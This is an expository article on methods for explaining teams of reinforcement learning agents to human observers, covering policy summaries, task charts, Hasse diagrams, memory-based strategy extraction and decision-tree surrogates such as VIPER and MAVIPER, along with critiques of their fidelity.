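# Explaining Teams of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Human Observers

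## How agent teams learn and what an explanation of one must show

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. They may steer warehouse robots or soldiers in a video game. What they learn is stored in the weights of neural networks, in a form no person can read. An observer, someone who watches or oversees the agents without being one of them, can see what they do but has no written plan to compare it with. Researchers have built methods to supply something like that plan, from charts of a typical run to answers to an observer's questions.

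A single agent picks an action in its current situation, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new situation. Nobody tells it which action was right. It learns by adjusting its behavior to make its total reward over time as large as possible. The result is a policy, a rule that gives, for every situation, either the action to take or a probability for each available action.

Many methods learn a policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than early ones. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard procedure, Q-learning, which corrects its estimate after every step:

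Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ shrinks later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the next situation is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new experience gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate moves halfway there, from 4 to 7. Once the estimates settle, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

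### From one agent to a team

The general model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next situation, and a reward for each agent. The agents act at the same time, and both the rewards and the next situation depend on the combination of their actions, called the joint action. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, and each usually sees only part of the situation.

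An agent team is a group of agents that train together and whose results depend on what all of them do. Its joint policy is the rule that gives the probability of each combination of the agents' actions in each situation. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) aim to explain this policy, and point out that there is still no global view of it once training ends.

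Teams differ in what information is available during training and execution. Under centralized training and execution, one controller receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action. At the other extreme, each agent learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The most common arrangement is centralized training with decentralized execution, in which the learning algorithm has access to all the information during training, but each agent then acts only on its own observations. This is practical, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) explain in *SMACv2*, because developers can often train in a simulator or laboratory where all the information is available, but must then run the system where it is not.

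Decentralized execution matters a good deal to the observer. Each agent draws its action separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, given what each agent has seen and done so far (its history h):

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

No component holds the team's plan while the team is running, so the agents must coordinate through behavior learned in training or through what they can see of the world and of one another. They may also lack a common clock. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work with agents that each log only their own tasks, so it can be impossible to tell from the logs which of two unconnected tasks came first.

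### Why a team cannot be read off its members

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible joint actions and policies. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, three have 125, and ten have nearly ten million. The number of policies grows even faster. By Amato's formula, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 32,768 deterministic policies over four steps, and a pair of such agents has more than a billion.

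A patient observer might still hope to study the agents one by one. The button game shows why this fails. Two agents each either press a button or wait, and the team's reward depends on the pair of choices:

| | Agent 2 presses | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 presses** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 0 | 2 |

(Tiny games of this form, called matrix games, are a standard check on team learning; *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes two of them.)

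The value of pressing for agent 1 depends on what agent 2 does. If agent 2 presses with probability p, pressing is worth 10p and waiting is worth 2(1 − p), so pressing is better only when p is above one sixth. If agent 2 presses one time in ten, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.8. Amato explains that an agent that learns alone arrives at Q-values that average over whatever its partners did during training. An accurate chart of agent 1's Q-values could therefore make pressing look like a poor choice, even though the game's best result requires it. The team can also get stuck with both agents waiting, because an agent that switches alone brings the reward down from 2 to 0.

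Descriptions of individual agents can miss their coordination entirely. Suppose a controller tosses one coin and has both agents press on heads and wait on tails. The team averages 6. If each agent has its own coin instead, their choices match only half the time and the average drops to 3. Each agent still presses half the time, so individually they look the same in both cases.

The same gap appears when an observer looks at each agent's most common behavior. In the 2025 paper, Boggess and colleagues make this point about showing agents' most likely task sequences side by side. For example, in 100 runs of a hypothetical warehouse, there might be 30 in which robot A goes north while B goes south, 30 in which A goes north while B goes east, and 40 in which A goes south while B goes north. North is the most common choice for both A (60 runs) and B (40 runs), so the side-by-side summaries show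 both robots heading north, although they never did so in the same run.

The rescue example has more steps. It comes from Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, where three robots carry out this plan:

| | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot I** | – | Obstacle | Victim |
| **Robot II** | Fire | Obstacle | – |
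| **Robot III** | Fire | – | Victim |

In the table, robots II and III fight a fire, then I and II remove an obstacle, then I and III rescue a victim. Robot I's row begins with a blank, and the rest of the row doesn't show why. Robot I has to wait because the obstacle can't be removed until the other two robots put out the fire, and it can't rescue the victim without robot III. The table also records only one possible run, so it doesn't show whether the team ever does the tasks in a different order.

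### The usual test environments

Much of the research on explaining teams uses a few simulated worlds. In search and rescue, robots on a grid fight fires, clear obstacles and reach victims, and some of the tasks need two robots. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes three more. In level-based foraging, agents and food have numbered levels, and agents can collect a piece of food only if their combined levels are at least as high as its level. In the multi-robot warehouse, robots that can see only a short distance find shelves and carry them to workstations, and they are rewarded only on delivery. In PressurePlate, agents stand on plates to unlock a series of rooms so that the team can reach a chest in the last one. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced StarCraft combat, in which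 each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view in a battle against the game's built-in AI.

Ellis and colleagues trained teams for the StarCraft battles whose agents could not see allies or enemies and received only the time step and their own identity number. On several maps these blind teams won as often as teams with normal observations, and the approach failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. The armies and starting positions never changed, so a memorized series of moves was often enough to win. Explaining a blind team's moves as reactions to the enemy would sound convincing but be false. Their revised benchmark, SMACv2, draws new armies and positions for every battle, so memorizing a series of moves no longer works.

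### What an explanation has to do

*AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019), a research agenda presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, is an early statement of the problem. It concerns systems that decide for people whose wishes conflict. In one example, a ride-sharing service puts Bob in a taxi with Alice and drops her off first. The service could tell him that her stop adds only five minutes, or that sharing saves him ten dollars, and it has to consider how much he may know about Alice. The agenda's measure of success is Bob's satisfaction. This suits a passenger better than someone in charge of robots, who could be satisfied with a wrong account of what they will do next. Two of the agenda's demands also apply to robot teams: explanations should include the other agents, and researchers should test explanations on people, though user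 studies remain scarce.

Explanations differ in what they explain. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or a whole policy. "Why did robot I wait just then?" is about one decision, and a correct answer may hold only for that moment, while "Which robots usually clear obstacles?" is about the policy. Boggess (2025) notes in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most of this literature concerns agents that act alone. Explanations of teams can also address something that no single agent has, so *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, a survey of cooperative teams, covers individual behavior, interaction, team strategy and the performance of the whole system.

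They also differ in when readability is introduced. A designer can train the policy in a readable form from the start, such as a set of rules or a decision tree. The policy is then its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent it, but a form simple enough to read may be too simple for the task. A designer can also train a neural network and explain it afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. This doesn't affect the team's performance, but the explanation is separate from the policy and may be inaccurate.

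Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agents actually do. Researchers can measure it by comparing the actions the explanation implies with the actions the agents take, over many situations. For a team, the comparison should cover joint actions. If an explanation gets each of five agents right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole team right only 59 percent of the time. Researchers can also test an explanation by having agents follow it. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) turned their explanations into instructions for the agents. The agents then won 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent under the original policy. This is good evidence that the explanations contain a working strategy, but weaker evidence that they contain this team's strategy, because different moves can win equally often.

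An explanation can have high fidelity and still be hard to understand. A complete copy of the agents' neural networks has perfect fidelity, but it is useless to a human reader. An explanation can also be too vague to be informative. Everyone understands "the robots help each other," but that statement is consistent with almost anything the team might do.

An observer most needs to know whether an explanation lets a person anticipate what the team will do. Researchers test this with forward prediction. They show people a new situation, ask what the agents will do in it, and compare the answers with what the agents then do. An operator must make the same kind of prediction when deciding whether to step in.

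People can understand one explanation better than another without liking it more. In a 2022 study, Boggess and colleagues showed people either a chart of the team's tasks or an animation of the same behavior. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. But of seven ratings, including satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for the chart.

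Finding an answer that the explanation already contains is not forward prediction either. One question in that study was which robots were required to remove an obstacle, and the chart showed which robots had removed it, so a correct answer shows only that the person can read the chart. The 2025 study by Boggess and colleagues came closer to testing prediction with its "why not" questions. People saw a map with an explanation of why a task had failed, then predicted what would happen on a second map. Even on a new map, a false explanation can earn full marks if researchers take the correct answers from the explanation instead of from a run of the team.

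For the rescue team, a lookup question would be "Which robots clear the obstacle?" A forward-prediction question would be "What does robot I do if robot III breaks down just after the fire is out?" The table has no entry for that case. An observer who understands that robot I needs robot III to rescue the victim can expect the rescue to fail, but whether robot I then waits beside the victim or wanders off depends on the trained policy.

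## Summaries of what a team usually does

A policy summary is a short account, in pictures, charts or words, of what a team usually does. Summaries help because most of what trained agents do is routine, and few people will watch hours of it to catch the moments that matter. A summary has to leave out nearly everything, so its usefulness depends on how its content is chosen.

### Clips of important moments

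Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, summarize a single agent with a few short video clips, much as sports scouts cut together scenes from a player's games. Their algorithm looks for situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference. For a self-driving car, it matters little which of two streets to take if both lead to the destination in about the same time. Whether to leave the highway matters more, because a missed exit can mean a long delay. The importance of a situation s is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values:

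I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over the actions a available in s. If an agent has three actions worth 12, 11 and 3, the situation has an importance of 12 − 3 = 9.

The algorithm runs the trained agent through simulated games and computes the importance of every situation. It keeps a fixed number of clips. Once the collection is full, a new situation replaces the least important one only if it is more important. Each clip also includes the steps just before and after the important situation, since a single frame means little without context. In experiments with a Pac-Man game, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. Important situations in this game include close encounters with ghosts and chances to eat a power pellet.

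A summary of five clips can easily show five versions of the same escape. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares a new situation only with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose the summary contains two escapes from ghosts, with importance 9 and 8, and a power pellet with importance 4. The agent then makes another escape, with importance 7. The original algorithm replaces the pellet with the new escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the more similar of the two earlier ones and keeps the pellet, because the new escape is less important than either.

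Amir and Amir acknowledge weaknesses in their measure. When there are many actions, the worst may be one that no agent would consider, which inflates the importance of the situation. (*I Don't Think So*, a 2021 method for comparing agents, uses a version of HIGHLIGHTS that takes the difference between the best and second-best actions instead, which lowers the importance from 9 to 1 in the example with values of 12, 11 and 3.) The Q-values are also the agent's own, so if the agent is badly trained, the measure may miss a situation that any person would call dangerous. The clips also don't show how often their situations occur. A viewer who sees five narrow escapes can't tell whether the agent has one in every game or had only five in 50 games.

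### What "important" means for a team

The importance formula assumes one agent choosing from one list of actions. It can be applied to a team in several ways, which can give different results. In the button game, the team's reward is 10 if both agents press, 2 if both wait, and 0 if their choices differ, so the range over joint actions is 10. For agent 1 alone, the range is 10 if its partner presses but only 2 if its partner waits.

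If agent 1 learned alone, with a partner that pressed with probability p, its Q-values give the situation an importance of

I = |10p − 2(1 − p)| = |12p − 2|

When p is one sixth, this is zero, so a summary based on agent 1's Q-values would assign no importance to the only decision in the game, even though the team has 10 points at stake.

A summary can also miss an important moment when robots can back each other up. Suppose two robots stand next to a fire that either could put out alone, and the team gets 10 if at least one does. The joint range is 10. But as long as one robot sprays, the other's choice makes no difference, so each robot's own range is 0, and clips chosen using either robot's range would leave out the fire. An observer who wants to know when the team could fail badly needs the joint range, while one deciding whether to remove a robot needs that robot's range given what its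 teammates will do.

The joint range also worsens the problem of irrelevant worst actions, because a large team has so many joint actions that the worst is probably one it would never take.

No published method appears to apply the HIGHLIGHTS range to a team's joint actions. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) notes that earlier methods for finding pivotal moments, including HIGHLIGHTS, cannot assess how important one agent is at a given moment in a multi-agent system. A few methods select moments for teams using other criteria.

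*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) finds critical situations by attaching a small network to each agent. The network learns to replace the agent's action with a random one where this hardly affects the reward, so the agent's own choice matters most in the situations where the network doesn't intervene. Agents also share lists of the situations in which they acted randomly, so that they don't all explore the same ones. Maliha and Hougen present the result as a way to find jointly critical states. This is doubtful, because each agent collects its data in its own copy of the environment, and the shared list just merges the individual lists. Randomizing one robot at a time would miss the fire in the example above, because the other robot would still put it out.

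*Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents the closest counterpart to a HIGHLIGHTS summary for teams, designed for people who work alongside robots. It uses a maze in which two players must each collect a jewel from behind a door. The door opens only while the other player stands on a button, so the players can divide the work in several ways. The method sorts recorded runs into clusters, one for each joint strategy. It then looks for each cluster's landmarks, which are situations that every run in the cluster passes through, such as one player standing on the upper button while the other picks up the upper jewel. The summary shows these landmarks in order, each with a short caption.

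To find where the strategies diverge, Pandya and colleagues measure how differently the players act under each pair of strategies, and select the situations where the average difference is above a threshold t:

(1/k²) Σ D( π(· | s, zᵢ) ‖ π(· | s, zⱼ) ) > t

Here k is the number of strategies, zᵢ and zⱼ are two of them, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Most of the selected situations show the players just before they commit to a strategy. Selecting situations by Q-values could easily miss such a moment. If two plans are equally good, the difference in Q-value between the best and second-best joint actions is zero, even though the players must then agree on a plan.

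*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects clips of a single agent by several criteria besides Q-values, and reports that viewers sometimes could not tell which part of the behavior a clip was meant to highlight. This would presumably happen more often with nine robots on the screen.

### The likeliest path as a chart

Boggess and colleagues (2022) choose which behavior to summarize by frequency instead of importance. They look for the team's most probable sequence of behavior and show it as a chart.

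The method first builds a policy abstraction, a small model of the team's behavior. The user supplies a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim or completed the rescue. The trained team then runs many times, and the method records each step as a situation, a joint action and the next situation. It replaces each situation with its feature values, so all situations with the same values become one abstract state. In the paper's example, three robots with six features each have 18 yes-or-no values in total, which allow 262,144 combinations. The trained team reached only 63 abstract states, connected by 577 transitions.

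Next, the method counts how often each transition occurred and turns the counts into probabilities. The probability of a path through the model is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Route-finding algorithms add up distances, however, so the method gives each transition a length of

−log T(s, a, s′)

where T is the probability of the transition from s to s′ under joint action a. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the shortest path is also the most probable one. With natural logarithms, a transition with probability 0.6 has a length of 0.51, and a certain one has a length of 0.

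Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest routes, then works outward from the starting state. It repeatedly takes the closest state it has not yet processed and checks whether going through it gives a shorter route to any neighboring state. It stops when it reaches a state in which all the tasks are done. The simpler method of always following the most probable transition can miss the most probable path. For example, if a first step with probability 0.6 leads to three equally likely continuations, each of those paths has a probability of 0.2, while a first step with probability 0.4 followed by a certain one gives a path with a probability of 0.4.

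Finally, the method follows the path, notes which robots complete a task at each state, and discards the states where no robot completes one. This produces a chart like the one for the rescue team, with a row for each robot and a column for each remaining state. In the paper's example, a path of eight states becomes a chart with three columns. In the first, one ground robot and the aerial robot rescue the victim. In the second, both ground robots remove an obstacle, and in the third, the aerial robot fights the fire. Robots that work together appear in the same column because the method assumes that partners complete a shared task at the same step.

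The most likely path can be improbable. If a path has three transitions, each with a probability of 0.6, the team follows it only 22 percent of the time (0.6³ = 0.216). Even if every transition has a probability of 0.9, the team follows a path of eight states in only 48 percent of runs. At that same probability, it would follow the longest path in the paper, which has 24 states, in about 9 percent of runs. A chart without a percentage doesn't show whether the team nearly always follows the path or usually does something else.

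The most likely path also may not produce the most likely chart, because the chart leaves out movement and waiting, so many paths can lead to the same chart. For example, the 22 percent path might have the robots clear the obstacle before they rescue the victim, while three other paths, with a probability of 20 percent each, have them rescue the victim first and differ only in where one robot waits. The method would then print the chart with the obstacle first, although the team rescues the victim first at least 60 percent of the time. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same chart would avoid this error.

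Boggess and colleagues call the abstraction sound, because every transition in it comes from at least one step that the team took, and they say the same of the chart. But depending on the features, the abstraction can join these steps into a path the team never took. Suppose a robot enters a doorway from the left and leaves to the right in half the runs, and does the reverse in the other half. If the features record only that the robot is in the doorway, the abstraction also contains a path on which it enters from the left and goes back out to the left. The abstraction gives this path a probability of 25 percent, the same as it gives each of the two real routes.

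The result also depends on how the method turns counts into probabilities. Suppose the team visits a state 100 times. It chooses joint action A 90 times, and 72 of those times the obstacle is gone afterwards. It chooses joint action B the other 10 times, and B always clears the obstacle.

| Transition | Share of all 100 visits | Share of the times the team chose the action |
|---|---|---|
| **A, obstacle cleared** | 0.72 | 0.80 |
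| **B, obstacle cleared** | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The shortest path uses A, which is what the team usually does, if the probabilities are shares of all visits. If they are calculated separately for each action, the path uses B, which the team chose only one time in ten. The 2022 paper mentions only "frequency counting" and doesn't give the denominator. In their 2023 paper, which uses the same abstraction, Boggess and colleagues define T as a function that takes a state and a joint action and returns a probability distribution over next states. The probabilities therefore add up to one for each action separately, regardless of how often the team chooses it. If the path search uses these values, it finds the path most likely to succeed when the team picks the right actions, which may not be the path the team is most likely to take under its policy. Multiplying each value by the frequency of its action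 would correct this.

### Task orders without a shared clock

A chart with columns needs a common timeline, which a team under decentralized execution may lack. In a 2025 paper, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Boggess and colleagues replace the chart with a Hasse diagram, in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first came earlier. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

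The algorithm builds the diagram from the agents' logs of a single run. The rescue team can serve as an example, with the addition of a fourth robot that checks the stairs alone:

| Robot | Tasks in its log, in order |
|---|---|
| **I** | Obstacle, victim |
| **II** | Fire, obstacle |
| **III** | Fire, victim |
| **IV** | Stairs |

The algorithm begins with an empty starting point and goes through the logs one at a time. From robot I's log, it creates points for the obstacle and the victim, then draws an arrow from the start to the obstacle and another from the obstacle to the victim. From robot II's log, it adds a point for the fire, with an arrow to the obstacle. The obstacle already has a point, so the algorithm just adds robot II's name to it. It also adds robot III's name to the points for the fire and the victim, and draws an arrow from one to the other. From robot IV's log, it adds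 a separate point for the stairs.

Then the algorithm removes every arrow that the others make unnecessary. The arrow from the fire to the victim goes, because the route through the obstacle already shows that the fire came first. So does the arrow from the start to the obstacle. Two branches remain:

Start → fire (II, III) → obstacle (I, II) → victim (I, III)

Start → stairs (IV)

The shared tasks put the first three robots' work in a fixed order, although no robot recorded all of it. Robot IV shares no tasks with them, so it could have checked the stairs before the fire, between the fire and the obstacle, between the obstacle and the victim, or after the rescue. One diagram covers all four orders, which would otherwise take four charts, but the run had only one of them. The missing arrows mean only that the order can't be determined from the logs, and the team may still have to do the tasks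 in a particular order.

Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams are correct and complete in a specific sense. Let ρ be a path through the diagram, ρⁱ the tasks on ρ that involve agent i, and traceⁱ the full task sequence in that agent's log.

- **Correct:** for every path ρ and every agent i, either ρⁱ is empty or its tasks appear in the same order as in traceⁱ.
- **Complete:** for every agent i, there is some path ρ on which ρⁱ is exactly traceⁱ.

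Both definitions compare the diagram with one agent's log at a time, so they guarantee less about the team than their names suggest. A diagram with a separate chain for each agent and no shared tasks would satisfy both. The diagrams show cooperation because the algorithm merges entries for the same task, but the proof doesn't cover the merging.

Arrows come only from the order of tasks within an agent's log, so the diagram can also miss a dependency between agents. For example, in the plan from the 2022 paper, the ground robot that helps rescue the victim then helps remove the obstacle, and the aerial robot goes from the victim to the fire. The diagram therefore has arrows from the victim to the obstacle and to the fire, but none between the obstacle and the fire. Yet the paper describes the fire as blocked by a wall and the obstacle. If the aerial robot can't reach the fire until the obstacle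 is gone, one of the two orders the diagram allows is impossible, and an observer might send the aerial robot to the fire too early.

Each diagram also describes only one run. To summarize the policy, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many runs and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. In their user study, they showed people the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, with the percentage of runs for each. The 2022 chart lacks these frequencies, but the approach works only if some runs produce the same diagram. In their largest search-and-rescue setting, all 100 runs produced different diagrams.

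### Action sequences from memory

Charts and Hasse diagrams list completed tasks, so they show little about a battle in which the interesting behavior is how the agents move and whom they attack. MEASE, which Wai and colleagues presented in 2026, summarizes actions instead. It first records many runs of the trained team (1,000 for each scenario in the paper), noting for each event which agent acted, what it did and when.

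A self-organizing neural network then stores these events in what Wai and colleagues call an episodic memory. The network adds each new event to an existing pattern if one matches closely enough, and otherwise creates a new pattern. It does the same with whole runs, which it stores as sequences of events with their outcome, such as a win or a loss. To record the order of events, it gives each new event an activation of 1 and reduces the activations of all earlier events by a fixed percentage. With a 10 percent reduction, three events in a row end up at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In a task where three agents balance a ball on a platform, the network reduced nearly 100,000 events to 3,883 event patterns and 59 patterns of whole runs. People can read these patterns directly, unlike the weights of the agents' own networks.

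MEASE retrieves stored events by time interval. It divides a run into ten windows and averages the events in each, giving more weight to those whose times match the window more closely. The published retrieval formula uses only the time of an event, so an average can mix events from different runs and describe something the team never did.

A filter then keeps an action only if at least M agents perform it:

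keep a if |{ i : aᵢ = a }| ≥ M

Wai and colleagues set M to 2. Finally, the method merges identical neighboring windows. For a StarCraft scenario in which four siege tanks fight their way to a target, this produces the following strategy:

| Steps | Actions | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **1–3** | West | Move away from the enemy |
| **4–6** | South, north | Spread out |
| **7–9** | West | Move away from the enemy |
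| **10–12** | East | Advance |
| **13–30** | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Concentrate fire on one enemy at a time |

This is short and easy to follow, and an observer could check it against a recording. But the filter keeps only the actions and how many agents perform them. It doesn't record which tanks go north and which go south, so an observer can't use the strategy to predict what a particular tank will do.

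A more serious problem is that the filter selects for agents doing the same thing, which is not the same as cooperation. In the maze with the jewels, one player stands on a button while the other goes through the door. They are cooperating closely, but with M = 2 the filter would drop both actions because they differ. It would also drop the robot that checks the stairs, and any scout or other specialist that works alone. Setting M = 1 would keep these actions, but then the filter would remove nothing. Four identical tanks are an easy case for this method. Displays of individual agents' recent decisions don't have this problem. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua, 2025) used such a display to identify both individual habits in StarCraft, such as fleeing, and shared ones, such as concentrating fire.

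Wai and colleagues tested the tank strategy by having the agents carry it out as a script, in ten experiments of 1,000 battles each. They also tested altered versions:

| What the tanks followed | Battles won |
|---|---|
| **The trained policy** | 93.7% |
| **The MEASE strategy** | 93.2% |
| **The strategy with "south, north" changed to "west, north"** | 88.1% |
| **The strategy with "west" at step 8 changed to "north, west"** | 69.9% |
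| **The strategy without the spreading moves** | 19.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the result as 93 percent of the original policy's performance, but by these figures it is 99.5 percent (93.2 / 93.7). The 93 percent seems to be the win rate, mistakenly reported as a share of the original performance.

The altered versions are the most informative part of the test. They show that the spreading moves are essential to the strategy and that the tanks win less often if those moves change even slightly. An observer could not learn this from watching the tanks win.

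Nearly equal win rates are weak evidence of fidelity, and they are even weaker in the tank scenario. Wai and colleagues list it as low in randomness, so a fixed script has a good chance of winning without reacting to anything, as the blind StarCraft teams did. The ball-balancing task would be a harder test, because the objects' positions change from run to run and a fixed list of directions should often fail. Wai and colleagues extracted a strategy for that task too, but they report script results only for the tanks.

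## Decision trees and programs that imitate the agents

A summary covers only what happened in recorded runs. A surrogate policy is a simpler model that imitates the learned policy, and it gives an action for every situation, including ones that nobody has recorded. The usual surrogate is a decision tree, which reaches an action through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Here is a hypothetical tree for robot I in the rescue team:

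| Is the obstacle gone? | Next question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No** | Is the fire out? | Clear the obstacle | Wait |
| **Yes** | Is robot III beside the victim? | Rescue the victim | Wait beside the victim |

This tree has depth two, because it asks two questions before each action. It has three decision nodes (the questions) and four leaves (the actions). A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ − 1 decision nodes and 2ᵈ leaves. In real trees, most questions compare a number with a threshold, such as whether a target is more than half a meter to the east.

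Unlike the chart of the rescue plan, the tree covers the case in which robot III breaks down just after the fire is out. It predicts that robot I will clear the obstacle and then wait beside the victim. But if robot III never broke down in training, the tree learned this branch from runs in which robot III was only late, and the neural network might act differently in a real breakdown.

### VIPER

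The obvious way to build such a tree is to record the network's decisions and fit a tree to them. The trouble starts when the tree makes a mistake. It then reaches situations that the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow, and makes more mistakes. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER. It treats the network as an expert and the tree as a student, and repeats four steps:

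1. Run the latest student and record the situations it reaches. (The first round uses the expert instead.)
2. Label each situation with the action the expert would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, favoring situations where a wrong action would cost most.
4. Train a new tree on this set.

After the last round, VIPER tests the trees and keeps the best one. The weight of a situation s in step 3 is

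w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward that the expert can expect from s, and the minimum runs over the available actions. If the expert always takes its best action, this is the same range of Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. A situation with a weight of 9 enters the training set 18 times as often as one with a weight of 0.5. A small tree can't get everything right, and the weights steer its few questions toward costly situations.

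The weights make VIPER's trees much smaller. For a perfect score of 21 in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, including leaves, while DAGGER, an earlier algorithm without the weights, needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459, so going from 20 to 21 took VIPER six times as many nodes. Smaller trees may still be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not make the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

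### Trees for a team

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extend VIPER to teams in two ways. The simpler algorithm, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree separately. While it runs one agent's tree, the teammates remain expert networks, so the tree never has to cope with another tree's mistakes. The weight for agent i also assumes that the teammates take their expert actions, a*:

wᵢ = Vᵢ − min Qᵢ(aᵢ, a*)

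This can go wrong when agents back each other up. In the example of the fire that either of two robots could put out for a reward of 10, the weight is zero for both robots because the other one always sprays. Neither tree learns from the fire, so the fire may keep burning when the two trees run together.

MAVIPER runs all the trees together, so its data include the situations that a team of trees gets into. Its weight averages over the actions b that the teammates might take:

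wᵢ = average over b of [ Qᵢ(aᵢ*, b) − min Qᵢ(aᵢ, b) ]

MAVIPER also grows the trees together, adding one level to each in turn. Before each addition, it uses temporary full trees to predict, for every data point, which agents' finished trees would choose the expert's action. If too few would, it drops the data point, because one agent's correct action helps little when its teammates' actions are wrong. In the experiments, MAVIPER kept a data point only if at most one tree was predicted to be wrong. This removes situations in which several trees would fail, so the finished trees may be least accurate where teamwork is most complicated.

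Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, found a cheaper way to coordinate the trees. Their algorithm, HYDRAVIPER, gives each situation a single weight for the whole team, using the average of the agents' Q-values:

w = V̄ − min Q̄(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The minimum runs over all the team's joint actions. HYDRAVIPER then trains each tree separately on situations drawn with these shared weights. The table compares the three weights in two small examples, assuming that the experts both spray or both press, and that MAVIPER's average counts each of the teammate's two actions equally:

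| | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire that either robot can put out** | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Button game** | 10 | 5 | 10 |

In both cases, HYDRAVIPER's weight equals the full amount the team has at stake. But HYDRAVIPER has to go through every joint action, and a team of seven traffic lights had 1,944 of them. For larger teams, it can divide the agents into groups.

### How well the trees performed

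Milani and colleagues tested their trees in three simple two-dimensional worlds. In physical deception, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is real. In cooperative navigation, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two predators chase two faster prey. They compared their trees with fitted Q-iteration, which fits a tree to estimated Q-values, and with a tree that only imitated recordings of the expert.

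When a single agent switched to a MAVIPER tree of depth 6, its team kept more than 75 percent of its performance in every environment. The algorithms differed more when a whole team used trees. These are the averages for trees of depth 4 against a range of opponents:

| | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation tree | Fitted Q-iteration | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defenders' success rate** | 77% | 33% | 24% | 0.4% | 89% |
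| **Times predators touched prey, per run** | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

The questions in the defenders' trees suggest why. With MAVIPER, each defender's tree relied mostly on the position of a different target, while with IVIPER both relied mostly on the real target's position. Both sets of trees imitate the same networks, so this difference comes from how the algorithms trained the trees. It doesn't show whether the original agents divide the targets between them.

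Chen and colleagues used two of these worlds and added simulated traffic lights at three intersections in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt. Their trees had a maximum depth of 4, or 15 decision nodes per agent. Lower numbers are better in every row except the second:

| | Networks | HYDRAVIPER | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative navigation, penalty** | 122.7 | 144.5 | 144.4 | 160.9 | 221.2 |
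| **Physical deception, reward** | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| **Cologne, queue length** | 18.9 | 16.7 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 137.7 |
| **Ingolstadt, queue length** | 23.0 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 169.4 |

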